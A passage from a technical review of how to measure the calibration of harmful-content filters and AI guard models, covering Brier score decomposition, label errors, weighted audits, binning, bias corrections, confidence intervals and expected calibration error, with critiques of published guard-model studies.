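Luo and colleagues then returned to harmful intent as the event and tested the score on prompts unlike its training data. They measured ranking, calibration and the performance of a fixed threshold separately, because any one can be poor when the others are good. The recalibration in the table uses a curve fitted to prompts like the training data and then left unchanged. F1 scores range from 0 to 1.

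| Test prompts | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration | F1 at original threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.925 |
| Round-trip English translation | 0.987 | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.202 | 0.135 | 0.734 |
| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 0.222 | 0.170 | 0.731 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 0.234 | 0.192 | 0.688 |
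| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.272 | 0.104 | 0.559 |

The ranking held up fairly well on WildJailbreak, but the Brier score was six times as high as on familiar prompts. Recalibration removed more than half of this error without changing the ranking. But the same recalibration curve more than doubled the Brier score on the round-trip translations, where the scores were already good.

Thresholds were also fragile. One threshold, chosen to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, caught only 3% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, while the best threshold for that limit would have caught 25%. When the team made stronger changes to the surface of the text in both harmful and harmless prompts, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, where neither recalibration nor a new threshold can help. When the team changed only the harmful prompts, the AUROC was misleadingly high, at 0.85 to 0.89, because the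 change itself distinguished them from the harmless ones.

### Fractional outcomes from sampled answers

Even a single target model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) account for this variation in the outcome they predict. They stop the target model after the first few tokens of an answer and let it continue from there 16 times. A judge model labels each completed answer, and the outcome is the share labelled unsafe. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the outcome is 0.25.

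ProbGuard is a guard model trained to predict this share from the prompt and the probabilities the target model gave to possible tokens at each step. An operator can use it to stop an answer before the harmful part appears.

The team's Brier score is the mean of (p − s)², where s is the share of unsafe answers. To compare it with an ordinary Brier score, take the squared error for each of the 16 answers separately and average:

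mean of (p − y)² = (p − s)² + s(1 − s)

If p and s are both 0.25, the Brier score is 0 against the share and 0.1875 against the individual answers. The fractional version is lower than an ordinary Brier score for the same forecasts because it leaves out the variation between answers, which no forecast made at that point could remove. The two should therefore not appear in the same ranking. Murphy's split still works, but uncertainty becomes the variance of the shares, which is at most b(1 − b).

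With Qwen3-8B as the target model and prompts from the PKU safety dataset, ProbGuard's Brier score was 0.0141, while the best of 13 other methods scored 0.1151. Part of this gap comes from the choice of event, since several of those methods classify text as safe or unsafe rather than forecasting how an unfinished answer will end.

Some of the remaining 0.0141 is also noise in the outcomes. Shares based on 16 answers typically differed by 0.071 from shares based on 128. Squaring that gives 0.005, which is roughly the Brier score that even a perfect forecast would have. Sampling more answers would reduce this noise but not the judge model's mistakes. The judge labels 5.8% of safe answers unsafe, so a request that the target model always answers safely would still have an average outcome of about 0.06.

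### Errors in the labels

Human labellers make mistakes too, and Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, work out what these do to calibration. Let f be the share of harmless messages that a labeller marks harmful, and m the share of harmful messages that the labeller marks harmless. If the errors are random, meaning that f and m are the same at every score, a level with a true harm rate of h will show

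observed rate = f + (1 − f − m)h

The differences between the levels shrink by a factor of 1 − f − m. Resolution depends on the squares of these differences, so it shrinks by a factor of (1 − f − m)². Suppose a careful labeller of the example filter's traffic has f = 1% and m = 10%.

| | Correct labels | Labels with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate at score 0.01 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Harm rate at score 0.20 | 5.0% | 5.5% |
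| Harm rate at score 0.90 | 71% | 64% |
| Reliability | 0.0026 | 0.0030 |
| Resolution | 0.0099 | 0.0078 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0196 | 0.0270 |
| Brier score | 0.0123 | 0.0222 |

The Brier score nearly doubles although the filter is the same. Harmless messages are so common that a 1% error rate produces 98 false "harmful" labels, alongside 180 correct ones. Labelling errors also distort reliability. They make the filter look more overconfident than it is at the top level, and they make the bottom score of 0.01 look almost exactly right when it is five times too high.

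Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, describes the same problem in meteorology. When observations contain errors, proper scores favour forecasts that predict the observations well over forecasts that predict the truth well. An operator who recalibrated to the labels in the table would replace a correct score of 0.002 at the bottom level with 0.012. Hanada and Futami confirm in experiments that recalibrating to faulty labels can make calibration worse.

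In general, neither labelling more messages nor taking a majority vote among labellers removes this bias. If we know f and m, we can remove it by subtracting f from each observed rate and dividing the result by 1 − f − m. Hanada and Futami show how to estimate f and m without correct labels, using either three or more labellers, or two labellers and two groups of messages with different harm rates. The method assumes that the labellers' errors are independent among messages with the same true label. When harms are rare, the correction needs precise estimates of f and m. For example, if we estimate f as 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate at the bottom level comes out at 0.3% instead of 0.2%.

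In practice, labellers often disagree systematically. Two people who labelled the same 1,050 answers for Mishra and colleagues marked 161 and 103 harmful, which suggests that they used different thresholds for harm. Berlin and Swanda gave human labellers a detailed policy that listed piracy as a crime, but three of the four did not flag a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free, and there were about 100 similar cases. Such errors affect one type of message, which may fall mostly at one score level, and the formula above does not correct them.

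A more detailed definition can reduce such disagreement, at least among models. With a one-paragraph definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harmful content in 47 of every 1,000 real conversations. Harassment occurred in only about 9 of every 1,000, so the disputed cases outnumbered the cases of harassment. With a definition of over 300 lines, the two models disagreed in 1.5 of every 1,000. Models that agree could still both be wrong, so Berlin and Swanda compare models from different companies to make shared mistakes less likely.

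Labels for refusals need the same checks. Luo and colleagues left one judge's labels out of their conclusions because the judge failed to recognise about 30% of plain refusals.

### Auditing the messages that pass

Operators usually label the messages that a filter flags, because reviewers look at those anyway. Suppose reviewers label the 1,000 messages that the example filter scores at 0.20 or higher, and the operator assumes that the other 9,000 are harmless. The 18 harmful messages at the bottom level are then counted as harmless, so the filter seems to have missed nothing, and the measured Brier score falls from 0.0123 to 0.0105. Almost all of the drop is in uncertainty, because the measured base rate falls from 2% to 1.82%. Reliability and resolution hardly change. If reviewers label only the messages that score 0.90 and the operator assumes the rest are harmless, the measured Brier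 score falls to 0.0081.

The remedy is to label a random sample of messages at every score level and weight the results to represent the full traffic. If reviewers label one in nine messages at some level, each labelled message counts as nine.

| Harm score | Messages | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 800 | 200 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
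| 0.90 | 200 | 200 | 142 | 1 | 142 |

This sample matches the true rates exactly, but chance could easily have produced one or four harmful messages in the bottom level instead of two. The weighted Brier score is again 0.0123, but it would be 0.046 without the weights because harmful messages make up 11% of the sample and only 2% of the traffic. For a filter with continuous scores, bands of scores can replace the levels.

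The operator already knows how many messages fall at each level, so it needs labels only to estimate the harm rates. A poor filter therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out. The paper proposes the method for platforms that have to report their accuracy under EU law. Berlin and Swanda also weight their results this way. They drew 200 suspicious and 1,000 apparently harmless conversations for each category, then adjusted the figures to the category's base rate in real traffic.

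Reviewers should not see the harm score while they label, since it could sway them and make their errors depend on the score. The annotators for *Paved with True Intents* saw only the raw prompt, without the earlier label or their colleagues' answers.

Within a level, reviewers can also sample more often from messages on which they suspect the filter is wrong. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) weights each labelled item by its chance of selection under even sampling divided by its actual chance, so a message that was twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much. The estimate stays unbiased even if the scores are uncalibrated, as long as every message on which the filter could be wrong has some chance of selection.

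In a test on images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about nine times lower than 100 chosen at random. The gain depends on how well the suspected errors match the real ones. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring suspected errors without first dividing the cases into groups did slightly worse than random sampling.

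The weights matter most for the share of harmful messages that a filter misses. *PinSieve* (2026), a system that sorts content by quality, passes some items automatically and audits only a fraction of them. It estimates the miss rate by weighting each audited item by one over its audit probability. In the table above, with a threshold of 0.20, the filter misses 2 of the 154 harmful messages in the raw sample (1.3%), but the weighted estimate is 18 of 200 (9%).

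PinSieve's developers also cap extreme weights so a single find cannot dominate the result. The cap makes the estimate steadier but can lower it. If the largest weight in the example were 5 instead of 9, the estimated miss rate would be 5%.

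## Estimating the three terms from a finite sample

The example filter has three score levels, so it is obvious which messages to group together. When nearly every message has its own score, the decomposition is uninformative until an operator groups messages with similar scores, and different groupings give different results. Sample size also matters, because the observed harm rate in a small group depends partly on chance.

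### Equal-width and equal-count bins

The simplest method cuts the scale into bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. When nearly all traffic scores close to 0, most of it lands in the first bin, which treats scores of 0.001 and 0.09 as the same. Higher bins may hold only a few messages, and small changes to the bins can then greatly change the results. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) show this in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* with daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, where plots of observed rain frequency against forecast probability looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

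A common alternative is to put the same number of messages in each bin. With ten bins, the example filter's 9,000 lowest-scoring messages fill nine of them. The tenth holds the 800 middle messages and the 200 top ones, which together have an average score of 0.34 and a harm rate of 18.2%.

| | Three score levels | Ten equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.00258 | 0.00255 |
| Resolution | 0.00989 | 0.00292 |
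| Uncertainty | 0.01960 | 0.01960 |
| Reliability − resolution + uncertainty | 0.01229 | 0.01924 |

Reliability hardly changes, but resolution falls by 70% because the tenth bin mixes messages with harm rates of 5% and 71%. The three terms also no longer combine to give the Brier score of 0.01229.

More bins would help. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a rule that the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the sample size, which gives about 22 bins for 10,000 messages. Even then, the last bin would combine the 200 top messages with about 255 from the middle level. For a misuse filter, placing some bin edges by hand at the operator's thresholds makes sense, so that no bin mixes messages the filter blocks with messages it passes.

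### The two within-bin terms

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing from the binned sum. Write p̄_k for the average score in bin k, and use it in the reliability term. Then

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + WBV − WBC

WBV = (1/N) Σ (p − p̄_k)²

WBC = (2/N) Σ (p − p̄_k)(y − h_k)

Both sums run over all messages and compare each message with the averages of its own bin. WBV is the within-bin variance of the scores. WBC is twice the within-bin covariance between scores and outcomes, and it is positive if the higher scores in a bin tend to belong to harmful messages. Both terms are zero if all messages in a bin have the same score.

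In the ten-bin example, only the last bin contributes to WBV, which is 0.00784, and WBC, which is 0.01478. Adding WBV and subtracting WBC brings the sum from 0.01924 back to 0.01229.

Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding WBC to resolution and subtracting WBV. The result, which they call generalised resolution, is 0.00986 for the ten bins, almost the same as 0.00989 for the three separate levels. In their test on 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the ordinary three terms together exceeded the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins, and generalised resolution depended much less on the number of bins.

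The gap between the two kinds of resolution is also the amount by which the Brier score would worsen if a dashboard showed reviewers only the average score of each message's bin. The displayed numbers would have a Brier score of 0.01924, which is 0.00694 worse than that of the original scores.

The extra terms do not fix every problem with binning. Hanada and Futami point out that opposite errors in the same bin can cancel out. Suppose a bin holds 500 messages with a score of 0.10 and 500 with a score of 0.30, and 20% of each group is harmful. The average score of 0.20 matches the harm rate, so the binned reliability is zero, although every score is off by 0.10. The error instead lowers the generalised resolution, so an operator might conclude that the filter needs retraining when recalibration would be enough.

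### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression chooses the groups from the data, on the assumption that the harm rate never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm, called pool-adjacent-violators, sorts the messages by score and starts with each one as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher harm rate than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their combined rate. It stops when no such pair remains. Here is a sample of eight messages:

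| Harm score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted harm rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The message at 0.10 is harmful and the next one is harmless, so they merge into a group with a rate of 1/2. Adding the harmless message at 0.30 lowers the group's rate to 1/3, and adding the one at 0.40 lowers it to 1/4. The messages at 0.60 and 0.70 merge in the same way.

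Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan build their CORP method on this algorithm. They use the fitted rates as the recalibrated scores and compare Brier scores, as Siegert does. In the example, the Brier score is 0.220 for the original scores, 0.156 for the fitted rates and 0.234 for the base rate. Reliability is 0.220 − 0.156 = 0.064 and resolution is 0.234 − 0.156 = 0.078. The three terms always combine to give the exact Brier score, neither reliability nor resolution can be negative, and nobody has to choose the number of bins.

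If a filter has a few score levels and the harm rate rises from each level to the next, as in the example filter, CORP gives the same terms as Murphy's formula. The two methods differ when a filter ranks messages backwards. In the attention-score experiment of Luo and colleagues, blocked requests had a success rate of 11% and passed requests 35%. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give both a rate of 27%. Resolution would be zero instead of 0.013, and reliability 0.343 instead of 0.356. CORP's resolution term therefore excludes information that an operator could use only by reversing the scores.

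A second paper titled *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), applies the method to solar flare forecasts. Forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. The Dublin forecasts were worse calibrated, with a reliability term of 0.034 against 0.007, but had higher resolution. Perfect recalibration would reverse the order, lowering the Dublin score to 0.159 and the Korean score to 0.177.

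### How chance inflates reliability and resolution

The eight-message example also shows a weakness of small samples. The fitted harm rate at a score of 0.90 is 100%, based on a single message. Bins have the same problem. Suppose a bin holds 20 messages with a score of 0.10, and the true harm rate at that score is also 10%. The filter is calibrated here, so the gap should be zero. But the bin will contain exactly two harmful messages only 29% of the time, and any other number produces a gap. Because the gap is squared, errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. On average,

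(score − observed rate)² = (score − true rate)² + true rate × (1 − true rate) / n

With n = 20 the last term is 0.09/20 = 0.0045, so this calibrated bin will on average look miscalibrated by that amount.

Chance also inflates resolution, because it pushes the bins' observed harm rates away from the base rate. If the scores are random numbers, the estimated resolution for N messages in K bins will average (K − 1)/(N − 1) of the uncertainty. For 1,000 messages in 50 bins of 20, that is 4.9%. With one message per bin, it is 100%. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* proves a related result, that the bias in squared calibration error becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample.

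Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, propose corrected terms. The correction estimates the chance scatter in each bin and subtracts it. With h_k and b now standing for the observed rates, let

A = Σ (n_k/N) × h_k(1 − h_k)/(n_k − 1)

B = b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

corrected reliability = reliability − A

corrected resolution = resolution − A + B

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty + B

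The corrected terms still add up to the same Brier score. For the bin of 20 messages with a score of 0.10, the correction works like this:

| Harmful messages found | Observed rate | Squared gap | Estimated chance scatter | Corrected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 0.0047 | −0.0047 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.0025 | 0.0067 | −0.0042 |
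| 4 | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0084 | 0.0016 |

The negative estimates are needed, even though a true squared gap can't be negative, because they bring the average corrected gap over all possible outcomes in this bin to its correct value of zero. Setting each negative estimate to zero would bring the bias back. The correction divides by n_k − 1, so it needs at least two messages per bin. Ferro and Fricker show that no version of the decomposition can be completely free of bias.

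For the example filter, the correction lowers reliability by only 1%, from 0.00258 to 0.00255, because even the smallest group has 200 messages. If we split the same groups into bins of 20 messages, chance would add about 0.0005 to both reliability and resolution, raising reliability by almost a fifth.

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that the bias also makes recalibration look better than it is. Replacing the scores in the bin of 20 with the bin's observed rate would appear to lower its average squared error from 0.0900 to 0.0855. On new messages, the error would rise to 0.0945, because the original score of 0.10 was already correct.

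To avoid this, *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) estimates the harm rates on separate data. It also allows cross-fitting, in which an operator splits the sample, fits the rates on each part and applies them to the other. It measures reliability as the average squared distance between the scores and the fitted rates. In the bin of 20, rates fitted on 20 other messages would give +0.0045 on average. Subtracting Brier scores, as CORP does, would give 0.0900 − 0.0945 = −0.0045. With separate data, then, the squared distance overstates reliability and the subtraction understates it. The true value here is zero, halfway between the two.

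*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that set insurance premiums. After isotonic recalibration, one way of calculating the decomposition seemed to understate miscalibration and another to overstate it. The paper attributes the understatement to errors in the fitted curve and the overstatement to overfitting. An operator who calculates both versions can see how much the estimate depends on the method.

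### Confidence intervals

Error propagation gives a quick interval. It starts from the uncertainty of each observed harm rate and works out how much that uncertainty moves the final term. If reviewers have labelled m_k messages in group k,

variance of reliability ≈ Σ [2(n_k/N)(p_k − h_k)]² × h_k(1 − h_k)/m_k

With all 10,000 messages labelled, the example filter's reliability of 0.0026 has a 95% interval from 0.0020 to 0.0032. With the audit of 1,400 messages from the previous section, the interval is 0.0017 to 0.0034. It is only 0.0005 wider because the unlabelled messages are nearly all at the bottom level, which contributes little to reliability.

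The formula fails for a well-calibrated filter. If every score matches the observed harm rate, all the gaps are zero and so is the calculated variance, even though another sample would give a different result. Simulation is a better way to check whether a filter could be calibrated. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan draw new outcomes assuming each score is the true probability, repeat the calculation many times and look at the range of results. If the example filter's score of 0.20 were correct, about 160 of its 800 middle messages should be harmful, give or take 22. Only 40 are, so chance can't explain the gap.

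*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) gets its intervals and tests by fitting a straight line instead of a flexible curve. A line is stable in small samples, and it is exactly right if the forecasts are calibrated or contain no information. It can fit poorly when the forecasts are informative but miscalibrated. A line through the example filter's bottom and top levels would predict a harm rate of 15% at a score of 0.20, where the true rate is 5%.

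The bootstrap can give a confidence interval for any of the three terms. It draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled messages, with replacement, recalculates the terms, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. Each resampled message should keep its audit weight.

The basic version assumes that messages are independent, but the messages in a misuse filter's traffic usually aren't. One person may send forty variants of the same request, and a campaign may spread one template over many accounts. Suppose the 200 messages at the example filter's top level come from 20 users who sent ten each, and each user's messages are nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless. The sample then holds about as much information as 20 independent messages, so the 95% interval for the 71% harm rate widens from 65–77% to 51–91%. The bias correction also assumes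 independence, so it would subtract far too little.

The remedy is to resample whole users or whole campaigns. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used an AI model called Jev to estimate the probability that a police report of a car crash in Texas mentions details such as a drunk driver or a burst tyre, and compared the results with 2,416 human judgments. One report could supply up to 16 judgments, so they resampled whole reports. They also shifted the interval for calibration error downwards, because resampling adds a second round of random variation, which inflates the error again.

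### How many harmful messages each group needs

When harm is rare, the number of harmful messages limits precision much more than the total number of labels. These are approximate 95% intervals for a low harm rate:

| Harmful messages found | True rate as a multiple of the observed rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 to 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.32 to 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.61 to 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

If a group contains two harmful messages, we can say little more than that the rate is low, but 20 are enough to estimate it to within roughly a factor of 1.6. Rafe and Das also require at least 20 before recalibrating a variable separately. For two variables with only five positive cases each, a new threshold seemed to improve results greatly, but they judged the improvement to be noise because different halves of the data gave very different results.

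Finding 20 harmful messages takes about 28 labels at the example filter's top level and 400 at the middle level. At the bottom level, where the harm rate is 0.2%, it takes about 10,000, more than the level contains, so the operator would have to pool several periods of traffic or accept a wide interval. In the previous section's audit, reviewers found two harmful messages among 1,000 at the bottom level, which is compatible with anything from 2 to 65 among the level's 9,000. With a threshold of 0.20, the filter could therefore be missing anywhere from 1% to 26% of the harmful messages.

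This uncertainty has little effect on the reliability term. Even if all 65 were at the bottom level, the harm rate there would be 0.7%, close to the score of 0.01. So an operator can have a narrow interval for reliability and still know very little about misses.

The number of harmful messages in the sample limits the number of bins. If a sample contains 200 harmful messages, at most ten bins can have 20 each. Bins with equal numbers of harmful messages would be narrow at the top of the scale and very wide at the bottom.

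### Coarse scores and the resolution floor

Some filters report probabilities to only two decimals, which can make calibration impossible when harm is rare. Rafe and Das found this problem in the output of Jev, a model that gave probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. Its smallest probability was therefore 1%, but some of the facts it was used to detect appeared in far fewer than 1% of reports.

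They prove a general limit. Let d be the smallest score above zero, z the share of messages with a score of exactly zero, and b the base rate. All other messages score at least d, so the average score is at least d(1 − z). A calibrated filter's average score equals the base rate. It follows that

b ≥ d(1 − z), and so z ≥ 1 − b/d

If the base rate is 0.1% and the smallest nonzero score is 0.01, a calibrated filter must give at least 90% of messages a score of exactly zero. A filter that never returns zero has an average score of at least 0.01, ten times the base rate. Its reliability term is then at least 0.009² = 0.000081, about 8% of the uncertainty term, however well it ranks messages.

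A score of exactly zero is calibrated only if none of the messages that receive it is harmful, and under the log score a single exception leads to an infinite penalty. It is better to record more decimals, or the logits themselves, because a filter may compute good probabilities that its interface then rounds to zero.

A filter can pass this test and still be miscalibrated. The example filter passes because its base rate of 2% is above its smallest score of 0.01, but that score is five times too high.

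### Reliability and expected calibration error

Papers on machine learning usually report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of reliability. The version closest to Murphy's term uses the same groups and the same gaps, but takes absolute values instead of squares:

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |p_k − h_k|

For the example filter this is 0.023, meaning that the score is off by 2.3 percentage points for the average message. The two measures emphasise different groups:

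| Harm score | Gap | Share of ECE | Share of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 52% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 17% | 28% |

Compared with reliability, ECE gives more weight to small errors that affect many messages and less to large errors that affect few. With the same groups, reliability is never smaller than the square of ECE. A filter can have a lower ECE than another but a higher reliability term, for example if it is nearly perfect on most traffic and badly wrong on a small part. ECE can't replace reliability in Murphy's equation, because absolute gaps do not add up to the Brier score.

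Estimates of ECE have the same problems with bins and chance. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that tests based on the uncorrected squared estimator reject well-calibrated models too often, and describes corrections for both the squared and absolute versions. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted recalibration curve. It shows that with absolute gaps, the curve only has to lie on the correct side of each score, whereas a squared measure needs the right harm rates.

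A more serious confusion comes from a second definition of ECE, which compares the filter's confidence in its predicted label with how often that label is correct. A message with a harm score of 0.10 gets the label "harmless" with a confidence of 0.90, so it shares a bin with messages that the filter labels "harmful" with a score of 0.90. Errors at the two ends of the scale can then cancel out:

| Harm score | Messages | Harmful | Predicted label | Confidence | Label correct |
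|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 80 | Harmless | 90% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 70 | Harmful | 90% | 70% |
| All | 1,100 | 150 | | 90% | 90% |

Here, ECE computed from confidence is exactly zero. ECE computed from the harm score is 0.036, because 30% of the messages with a score of 0.90 are harmless, three times as many as the score implies. An operator who blocks at 0.90 needs to know this, so the harm-score version is better for a misuse filter. With ten equal-width bins, the example filter has an ECE of 0.023 by harm score and 0.015 by confidence.

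Papers sometimes mix the two definitions. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) defines ECE using the positive-class score, but its estimation formula compares that score with the accuracy of the predicted label. Taken literally, that formula would give the example filter an ECE of 0.95, because it compares a score of 0.01 with an accuracy of 99.8%.

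### What to report

A reader can check and compare published values of the three terms if the report includes:

- the number of labelled messages and of harmful ones, in total and in each group
- the grouping method with its bin edges, and the terms under at least one other grouping
- the within-bin terms or generalised resolution, so that the sum equals the Brier score
- the bias correction, or the data used to fit the recalibration curve
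- a 95% interval for each term, and whether the bootstrap resampled messages, users or campaigns
- the smallest nonzero score and the share of messages with a score of exactly zero
- the definition behind any ECE, with its bins

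## What published tests of guard models show

Published tests of guard models usually report expected calibration error (ECE) and F1, and sometimes a Brier score. The terms in Murphy's decomposition help us interpret these figures and choose how to fix a model.

| Reliability | Resolution | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The filter recognises harm and its scores match the traffic | Set a threshold and keep auditing |
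| Bad | Good | Overconfident training, or a base rate unlike that of the training data | Recalibrate the scores |
| Good | Bad | The filter can't tell most harmful messages from harmless ones, and its scores stay near the base rate | Retrain, or give the filter more context |
| Bad | Bad | The messages or the event differ from those in training | Check the labels, retrain, then recalibrate |

There are no agreed cut-offs for good and bad reliability or resolution, but comparing both terms with uncertainty helps. For the example filter, the reliability term is 13% of uncertainty and resolution is 50%. Recalibration is worthwhile, but half of the uncertainty would remain.

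The second row also includes filters that rank messages backwards. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a classifier that is certain and wrong every time has the highest possible resolution. An operator should therefore check the AUROC before recalibrating with isotonic regression.

### The first broad study of guard-model calibration

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. All nine can classify answers and six can also classify prompts. They calculated ECE from confidence in the predicted label, using 15 bins of equal width.

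WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. The usual problem was overconfidence. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%, which their accuracy did not justify.

Calibration also depended on which model wrote the answers. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. These groups contained only 62 and 33 answers, so chance could explain a difference of several points, but it is unlikely to explain one of 34.

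The team tried three repairs:

- Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant. A constant above 1 moves every score towards 0.5.
- Contextual calibration divides the probability of each label by the probability the model gives that label when the message is a single space.
- Batch calibration works similarly, but uses the model's average output on a batch of real messages instead of its output for a space.

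Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Temperature scaling lowered average ECE on answers for eight of the nine models, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Batch calibration raised average ECE on prompts for all six models.

### Test sets with only one class

Two of the seven prompt datasets behind these averages contain only harmful prompts. According to the paper's appendix, SimpleSafetyTests has 100 and HarmBench Prompt has 239. Their base rate is 100%, so uncertainty is 1 × 0 = 0. Resolution is also zero, because every group of scores has a harm rate of 100%. The Brier score on these datasets therefore equals the reliability term, but it is weak evidence of calibration in real traffic.

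We can see the problem by testing the example filter on its 200 harmful messages alone:

| Harm score | Harmful messages | Correct score in full traffic | "Correct" score in this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 142 | 0.71 | 1 |

All three scores are too high for full traffic but look too low in this test, where the ECE is 0.32. If the operator recalibrated the filter correctly for its traffic, the ECE in this test would rise to 0.49. A filter that gave every message a score of 1 would have a perfect ECE of zero here.

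If a guard model is nearly certain of all its verdicts, its ECE on a dataset of only harmful prompts is roughly the share of prompts it misses. On HarmBench Prompt, the ECE was 68.1% for Llama Guard and 8.8% for Llama Guard 3. This difference probably comes more from how many harmful prompts the two models detect than from their calibration.

Leaving out the two datasets changes the study's results for prompts. The table gives average ECE in percent, before and after contextual calibration (CC).

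| Guard model | All seven datasets | With CC | Five mixed datasets | With CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

On the mixed datasets, Aegis-Guard-Permissive replaces WildGuard as the best calibrated model, and the differences between models are much smaller. Contextual calibration now helps only two of the six.

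Given a single space as input, WildGuard assigns a probability of only 0.5% to the harmful label. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets on this blank input, which multiplies the odds of harm by 199 and raises a harm score of 0.01 to 0.67. These higher scores reduce expected calibration error (ECE) on the two all-harmful datasets, from 4.4% to 0.2% and from 6.3% to 0.1%. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are harmless, ECE rises from 33.8% to 58.7%.

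The study's test with jailbreak attacks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) is weak evidence that WildGuard is overconfident on such prompts. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on them but an ECE of 34.9%. The prompts are probably all harmful, although the paper's table of class counts leaves this dataset out. If they are, WildGuard missed 13.4% of them, and overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. At least 21 points would have to come from correct verdicts with too little confidence.

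The results for answers in the main comparison are easier to interpret because all four datasets contain both harmful and harmless answers, with the harmful share ranging from 17% to 55%.

### The lowest calibration error and the most misses

Even on balanced data, the model with the lowest ECE may be a poor filter. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose language models and guard models on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. About half the items were harmful, so uncertainty is 0.25. The table shows the five general-purpose models in Hu's main ranking. Its last column gives the resolution of each model's yes-or-no verdicts, calculated here from the false alarm and miss rates.

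| Model | ECE | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Resolution of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 10% | 54% | 0.041 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 27% | 8% | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 15% | 26% | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 40% | 10% | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 85% | 8% | 0.003 |

OLMo has the lowest ECE but misses more than half of the harmful items, and its verdicts have less than half the resolution of Gemma's. The full scores could have more resolution than the verdicts, but Hu also found that OLMo's confidence is much worse than Gemma's at separating correct verdicts from mistakes.

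Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. Each half again contains only one class, and the two values largely reflect Llama's 8% miss rate and 85% false alarm rate.

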